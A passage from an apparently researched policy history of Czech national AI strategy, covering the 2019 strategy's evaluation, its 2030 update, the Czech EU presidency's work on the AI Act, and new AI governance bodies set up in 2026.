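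A small country could have contributed ideas on avoiding unsafe AI races without having a large AI industry. Few countries the size of the Czech Republic had a private company working on general AI, and fewer had one that, like GoodAI, also ran workshops and competitions on its risks. The government knew of GoodAI, which appears in the strategy's list of firms. The Human-Level AI Conference had brought more than 40 expert speakers to Prague only months before the ministry began writing the strategy. In chapter 7, the government described AI as an opportunity to become an active and strong player internationally, with a clear position and clear priorities, and it planned to take part in working groups at the EU, the OECD and the United Nations.

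This second argument is uncertain because the evidence for an active Czech debate comes mostly from one company's account of its own events. An international conference in Prague does not show that Czech voters, or even Czech officials, were discussing general AI.

The missed chance was therefore modest. The ministry could not reasonably have been expected to draw up a policy on superintelligence in seven weeks, but it could easily have asked someone to follow the subject. The strategy already provided for a research centre on the social effects of AI, a forum to monitor legal and ethical rules, and a revision of the goals after 2021. Adding one sentence to the remit of any of these would have been enough. The research centre would have been well suited to take up Havrda's suggestion of looking for the points at which governments might need to act.

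### Advanced AI in the 2030 strategy

Heads of government were already discussing advanced AI when the Czech government adopted its updated strategy in 2024. The update, *Národní strategie umělé inteligence České republiky 2030*, describes the AI Safety Summit as an important global platform for discussing the opportunities and risks of AI, especially of "frontier models", the most capable models of their time. It notes that participants at the 2023 summit in Britain agreed on a common approach in the Bletchley Declaration. It also summarises the EU's AI Act, including the duties of developers of general-purpose models and the further provisions for models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many different tasks, which is a less demanding standard than general AI.

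These passages are in the background part. The seven chapters of goals do not mention general AI, and none of the measures is specifically about frontier models. The chapter on security does mention "loss of control", but it refers to the risk that the country could lose control of key parts of the value chain by depending on risky foreign suppliers. The analysis of threats similarly lists the development outside the EU of advanced technologies such as large language models among its worries about Czech and European competitiveness.

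The current strategy has a separate chapter on safety, under the National Cyber and Information Security Agency and the Ministry of Industry and Trade. It adds the English words "safety" and "security" in brackets to show which meaning of *bezpečnost* is intended. It calls for AI systems to be robust, reliable and regularly checked throughout their life, and to pose no unreasonable risk even when someone misuses them. Typical measures include guidance for developers, public education, regular checks of AI outputs and Czech participation in international discussions.

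The chapter still treats safety mainly as a matter of cybersecurity. It explains that AI systems inherit weaknesses from ordinary sensors, networks and software and add new ones, for example when an attacker manipulates a model so that small changes in the input cause large errors in the output. The Czech government wrote that AI is no different from conventional IT in this respect. This approach is sound for protecting a system from outsiders, but it offers little help when a system behaves in ways its developers did not intend, which is the problem behind most concern about loss of control.

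The update goes further than its predecessor on misuse. The government wants to keep AI that is relevant to national or European security from actors who could use it to threaten the country or international security. Its measures are foreign investment screening, regular risk assessments, and warnings to companies and universities about unwanted technology transfers. These address who obtains Czech technology, but not what the country would do about a dangerous model developed elsewhere.

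The plans do not include a Czech AI safety institute either. Three Czech technical universities take part in AI-MATTERS, a European network where firms can test AI for manufacturing under real conditions, and the government intends to build capacity to certify that systems comply with the law. The research chapter calls for AI projects to meet high standards of safety and resilience and includes a promise of stable funding for AI in cybersecurity, but it contains no programme on the control of advanced systems. The strategy does recommend developing scenarios of the future, the method GoodAI had applied to the AI race in 2018, but these scenarios concern AI's effects on the environment, energy security and the supply of raw materials.

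## What was carried out and what replaced the strategy (2019 to 2026)

The AI Committee was formed in 2019, after the cabinet approved the strategy. The minister of industry and trade was to chair it, but by 2024 a section head at the ministry did, according to the Czech government's 2030 strategy. By then the committee was a working group of the Committee for the Digital Economy and Society, which belonged to the Government Council for the Information Society. It had to meet at least twice a year. Its membership had grown from twenty to thirty and included AMSP ČR, the small-business association.

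The chair's rank mattered because the lead bodies had no power over other ministries. A minister who was also deputy prime minister could press a colleague who fell behind, while a section head could do little more than ask for a report.

Progress reports were due every year, but the 2030 strategy, the revised version issued in July 2024, describes only one evaluation. The ministry carried it out at the turn of 2022 and 2023, and the cabinet noted it in April 2023.

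### The ministry's evaluation

The ministry sorted the strategy's 177 goals by deadline and by progress:

| Deadline | Met | Under way | Not carried out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 39 | 38 | 13 | 90 |
| 2027 | 9 | 37 | 17 | 63 |
| 2035 | 1 | 18 | 5 | 24 |
| All goals | 49 | 93 | 35 | 177 |

About a year after the first deadline, the lead bodies had met 43 per cent of the goals for 2021, and almost as many were still under way. The figures for 2035 mean little so early, since "under way" can cover anything from a first meeting to a nearly finished project. The ministry evaluated progress with the institutions responsible for each chapter, so the lead bodies were partly judging their own work.

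The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note drawing on a survey and interviews from 2024, repeats the totals but calls the goals "projects". Many of the goals were analyses or consultations, so the word "projects" makes the results sound more concrete than they were.

The ministry found the most progress on the labour market and education. Most of the unmet goals for 2021 were in research, in law and ethics, and in the chapter on industry, services and public administration. Law and ethics had the most unmet goals overall.

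The government gave no reasons for these failures when it summarised the evaluation. Chapter 5, on the labour market, may have done well because most of its goals for 2021 were analyses and proposals that the labour ministry could finish largely alone. But chapter 6, on law and ethics, also consisted mostly of analyses, so this cannot fully explain the difference. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act in 2021, the year the first Czech goals fell due, was probably also a factor. The Office of the Government had little reason to complete national work on liability or certification if EU law was about to change the rules. This would not excuse a failure to write model procedures for data protection, where the EU regulation already applied, but the published totals do not show which goals the office missed.

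Křepelka (2025) gives a more basic explanation for public administration in *Artificial Intelligence in the Czech Government*, arguing that advanced uses of AI need well-digitised offices and that Czech digitisation remains perfunctory. Until recently the government used AI only for chatbots and internal analyses. The 2030 strategy also identifies two general weaknesses, a lack of long-term funding specifically for AI and a shortage of officials able to apply AI legislation.

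### What became of individual plans

The Expert Platform started on time and was still in contact with the government in 2024, as a non-voting permanent guest of the AI Committee. The 2030 strategy describes the platform's aim but not its results. A technology committee set up by the Government Council for Human Rights now represents human rights on the AI Committee and has a vote.

The European centre of excellence in AI that Babiš promised probably never came about in the form he described. In its 2024 overview of Czech AI research, the government lists the universities, the research network AICZECHIA, the supercomputing centre IT4Innovations and the National Centre for Industry 4.0, but no such centre. RICAIP, a centre for industrial production with test sites in Prague, Brno and Saarbrücken and funding of 1.22 billion crowns, resembles the plan in some respects, but the OECD dates its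 start to 2016, three years before the strategy.

The plan for a European testing centre fared better. AI-MATTERS, a testing network that includes three Czech universities, started in 2023, two years after the deadline. It covers manufacturing, one of the two fields the strategy proposed, but the universities share it with organisations from seven other countries.

Research funding is the best-documented part of the record. A 2023 Technology Centre Prague study, cited in the Czech government's 2030 strategy, found that public funders had put 11.44 billion crowns (about €452 million) into AI projects since 2017. The Technology Agency contributed the most, more than 4.5 billion. Roughly 2 billion went to basic research on AI and a similar amount to applied research. The rest, almost two-thirds of the total, went to projects that were not primarily about AI technology.

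Only part of this can be attributed to the strategy. The total includes two years before the strategy's approval, and annual spending on AI research stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 billion crowns from 2021 to 2023. Most of the money came through general competitions, although the strategy had called for ones aimed at AI. By 2024 a few competitions named AI as a topic, and one included research on its effects on society. The government still considered public support insufficient. It has since started TWIST, a programme worth 5 billion crowns between 2025 and 2031 for AI, quantum technologies and semiconductors. The programme's first call was for AI research.

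In 2023 the Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs opened an online retraining platform, *Jsem v kurzu* ("I'm on a course"), that matches people with courses. The state pays up to 82 per cent of the price of a digital course, with a limit of 50,000 crowns per person over three years. The scheme has about 2 billion crowns from the EU's recovery fund, which did not exist when the ministry wrote the strategy. It covers digital skills in general, including AI. Because it began in 2023, it cannot explain the good marks for education and the labour market in an evaluation that the ministry had carried out that winter. The OECD gives the scheme's budget but not the number of people who found better work through it, which would be the best test of chapter 5's hopeful view of employment.

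Regulatory sandboxes took the longest. The strategy had called for an analysis of suitable sectors by 2021. The AI Act then required every member state to provide an AI sandbox, originally by 2 August 2026, according to Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026). The Czech sandbox was still in preparation when the AI Committee discussed it on 1 December 2026, according to the Ministry of Industry and Trade (Ministerstvo průmyslu a obchodu, 2026).

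### Havrda in government and the EU presidency

On 3 February 2022, GoodAI announced that Havrda had left to become deputy minister for European affairs. The company expected him to work on climate, the environment and digital governance. According to his Prague Summit biography, his duties were to help coordinate Czech positions on EU policies and to support the Czech presidency of the Council of the European Union in the second half of 2022.

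The minister for European affairs worked within the Office of the Government, which led work on the strategy's chapters on law and ethics and on international cooperation. Havrda had therefore joined the office with the most unmet goals, though he is hardly responsible for those due in 2021, before he arrived.

AI was on the agenda of the Czech presidency, as the strategy had called for. The country holding the presidency chairs most negotiations between member states, so the Czechs took over those on the AI Act from France. The act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, bans some uses outright and sets requirements for high-risk ones. Ivan Bartoš, the deputy prime minister for digitalisation, called the act a priority and wanted member states to agree on a common position by the end of the year, according to IAPP's *Upcoming Czech presidency prioritizing digital approach*. He presented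 the presidency's digital programme to members of the European Parliament in July, as Agence Europe reported in *AI, digital ID wallet and cybersecurity of institutions*.

StandICT.eu describes some of the choices the Czechs put to the other governments. The draft defined AI partly through an annex of techniques. One option was to delete the annex and move the techniques into the law itself, so that the Commission could only clarify existing categories. Some governments also found the list of high-risk uses too broad and wanted to include a use only if an impact assessment supported it. The governments could keep the French text, change the list, or add general criteria for deciding when a risk was significant.

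Impact assessment was Havrda's speciality, but the demand came from other member states and nothing connects him with the Czech proposals.

Member states reached a common position before the presidency ended. It covered the classification of high-risk systems, exemptions and a new European AI Board. Bartoš called it a "delicate balance" between industry's interests and fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *Council of the European Union settles on proposed AI Act language*. When the act came into force in August 2024, Bartoš's office claimed that the Czech presidency had contributed significantly to it, as European Newsroom reported. The office had an interest in saying so, but the claim is fair, because the common position was the member states' starting point for negotiations with the Parliament. The strategy did little to bring about this Czech contribution, since any country holding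 the presidency in late 2022 would have had the Commission's proposal on its agenda.

Bartoš is the Czech official who appears in these accounts. Havrda probably had some part in the AI Act, since his job included digital governance and coordinating Czech positions, but there is no record of what he did. It is also unclear when he left the post, and there are no known public statements by him on AI since then.

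### How the 2030 strategy was made

The ministry started the update after the evaluation, mainly because the technology had advanced and the EU was about to adopt its own AI law. It consulted far more widely than in 2019. A working group under the AI Committee brought together ministries, companies, academics, social partners and non-governmental organisations, and other experts attended drafting meetings on particular subjects. In May 2023 the Aspen Institute Central Europe and prg.ai, an association that promotes AI in Prague, held two round tables with researchers and industry.

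A public consultation that summer drew 517 responses. Most respondents viewed AI positively but were aware of risks, and they saw the most promise in cybersecurity, health care, education, public administration and industry. In February 2024 officials also heard from experts from the Netherlands, Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. The ministry again turned for evidence to the Technology Centre, which had led the 2018 study. The centre's new work included an analysis of how generative AI would affect jobs.

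The 2030 strategy still has seven areas, but they have changed. Security and public administration now have their own chapters, and funding and international cooperation no longer do. The government replaced the three deadlines with a single date and cut the number of goals from 177 to 29.

Much of the detail moved to an action plan, which the government updates regularly. Ministries propose projects for it, each with a responsible institution and a source of funding, and the AI Committee decides which ones to include. This corrects an important fault of the 2019 strategy, whose tools had neither deadlines nor budgets. Moving the detail out also makes the strategy harder to judge a failure, because goals such as "excellent scientists developing artificial intelligence" are too broad for anyone to say when the country has met them. The funding still comes from ministry budgets, the national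 recovery plan and EU programmes.

The Ministry of Industry and Trade remains the main coordinator. According to the OECD, it shares responsibility for the seven areas with the ministries of education, labour and the interior, the Office of the Government, the cybersecurity agency and the government's research council.

The update also addresses some of the criticism of how the 2019 strategy handled rights. Its analysis of threats includes discrimination by AI and harm to privacy and to the rights of workers and authors. One goal in the chapter on public administration is for public services to use AI ethically and transparently and to guarantee equal opportunities. The chapter on law and ethics calls for enough experts to supervise AI and enforce the law. This was not a goal in 2019 because there was no law specific to AI to enforce.

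### Czech AI policy in 2026

Babiš became prime minister again in December 2025. On 12 January 2026 his cabinet appointed Lukáš Kačena government commissioner for AI, starting in February. Kačena had led prg.ai since 2022, according to *prg.ai Leadership Changes* (2026). The previous commissioner, Jan Kavalírek, went on to represent companies and researchers from Central and Eastern Europe in Brussels. The main aims of the new post are to reduce bureaucracy and increase competitiveness, according to *Industry and research in Central and Eastern Europe speak with one voice*.

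Kačena's job covers the AI strategy, legislation, research, international cooperation and the use of AI by companies and the state. *AI jako priorita vlády* (Kačena, 2026), a presentation from March, lists the country's problems, including weak support for AI research, the departure of talented people, dependence on foreign technology and slow adoption by companies and the state. Many of these resemble the problems in the 2018 study.

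In his survey of 25 public bodies a month later, eleven had internal rules on AI, nine were preparing them and five had none, as Kačena (2026) reported in *Mapování aktuálního stavu AI ve veřejné správě*. The Ministry of Education did not take part. A guide to the ethical use of AI in public administration had appeared in February, so the bodies without rules had a starting point. By September Kačena was planning shared support so that offices would stop developing their own tools separately, according to Domácí Politika's *Kačena chce úřadům dát společné nástroje pro umělou inteligenci* (2026). Researchers are developing some tools that could help. *Local, verifiable, under human oversight* describes one of them, a legal assistant based on about 300,000 documents, in a project led by Ján Matejka of the Institute of State and Law.

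The law applying the AI Act is late. Member states had to name their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. The previous government, under Petr Fiala, approved a plan for applying the act in May 2025, according to *The government approved a key document for the development and safety* (2025), an announcement by the Czech standards office, ÚNMZ. The cabinet did not approve the bill until 9 November 2026, and the Chamber of Deputies still has to pass it. In its explanatory report, the ministry warned that the Commission could start proceedings against the country for the delay.

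Under the bill, the Czech Telecommunication Office becomes the main supervisor and can impose fines. The central bank supervises AI in banks and insurance companies, and the data protection office has a smaller role. The Czech Agency for Standardisation runs the sandbox. Domácí Politika puts the cost at more than 207 million crowns from 2026 to 2028, with at least 24 posts at the telecommunication office. That office opened a department for AI supervision on 1 September, before the law was in place, as Sedlák reported in *ČTÚ rozjíždí dohled nad umělou inteligencí, nové oddělení zahájilo provoz*.

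Two disputes were still unresolved when the bill reached the cabinet. The data protection office questioned its role and expected to receive too little money for its new tasks, while the cybersecurity agency wanted to give opinions only on matters covered by its own legislation. Both disputes concerned the kind of expertise that the 2030 strategy had identified as scarce.

The bill is lenient towards companies that make mistakes. An authority can first ask a firm to fix a problem, and if the firm does, no proceedings are opened, according to Ministerstvo průmyslu a obchodu (2026). Fines for public bodies cannot exceed 10 million crowns. Czech diplomacy has moved in the same direction since 2022. The European Parliament's approval of the postponement of parts of the AI Act was largely the result of Czech work, according to Sedlák, in *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé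 inteligence*.

On the day it approved the bill, the cabinet created a Government Council for Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the prime minister. Vladimír Mařík of the Czech Technical University had proposed it, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Je to velké téma, říká o AI Babiš a založí Radu vlády* (2026). Its unpaid members include Mařík, the university's rector Michal Pěchouček and the entrepreneurs Ondřej Vlček and Martin Rehák. They can take proposals directly to the prime minister, selected ministers or Kačena. Kačena told Brejlová in *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák* that the government would get a better idea of where it needed to act quickly.

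The Council is to concentrate on AI in public administration, small and medium-sized firms and start-ups. Its stated priorities do not include the risks of advanced AI. The Council is also to coordinate the national strategy, which is already the job of the AI Committee. With the prime minister as chair, it could give the strategy the political weight that the committee lost when a section head took over. The committee still exists, and at its meeting on 1 December it discussed the new Council, AI's effects on the labour market and EU plans for very large AI computing centres. It is not yet clear how the two bodies will divide the work.
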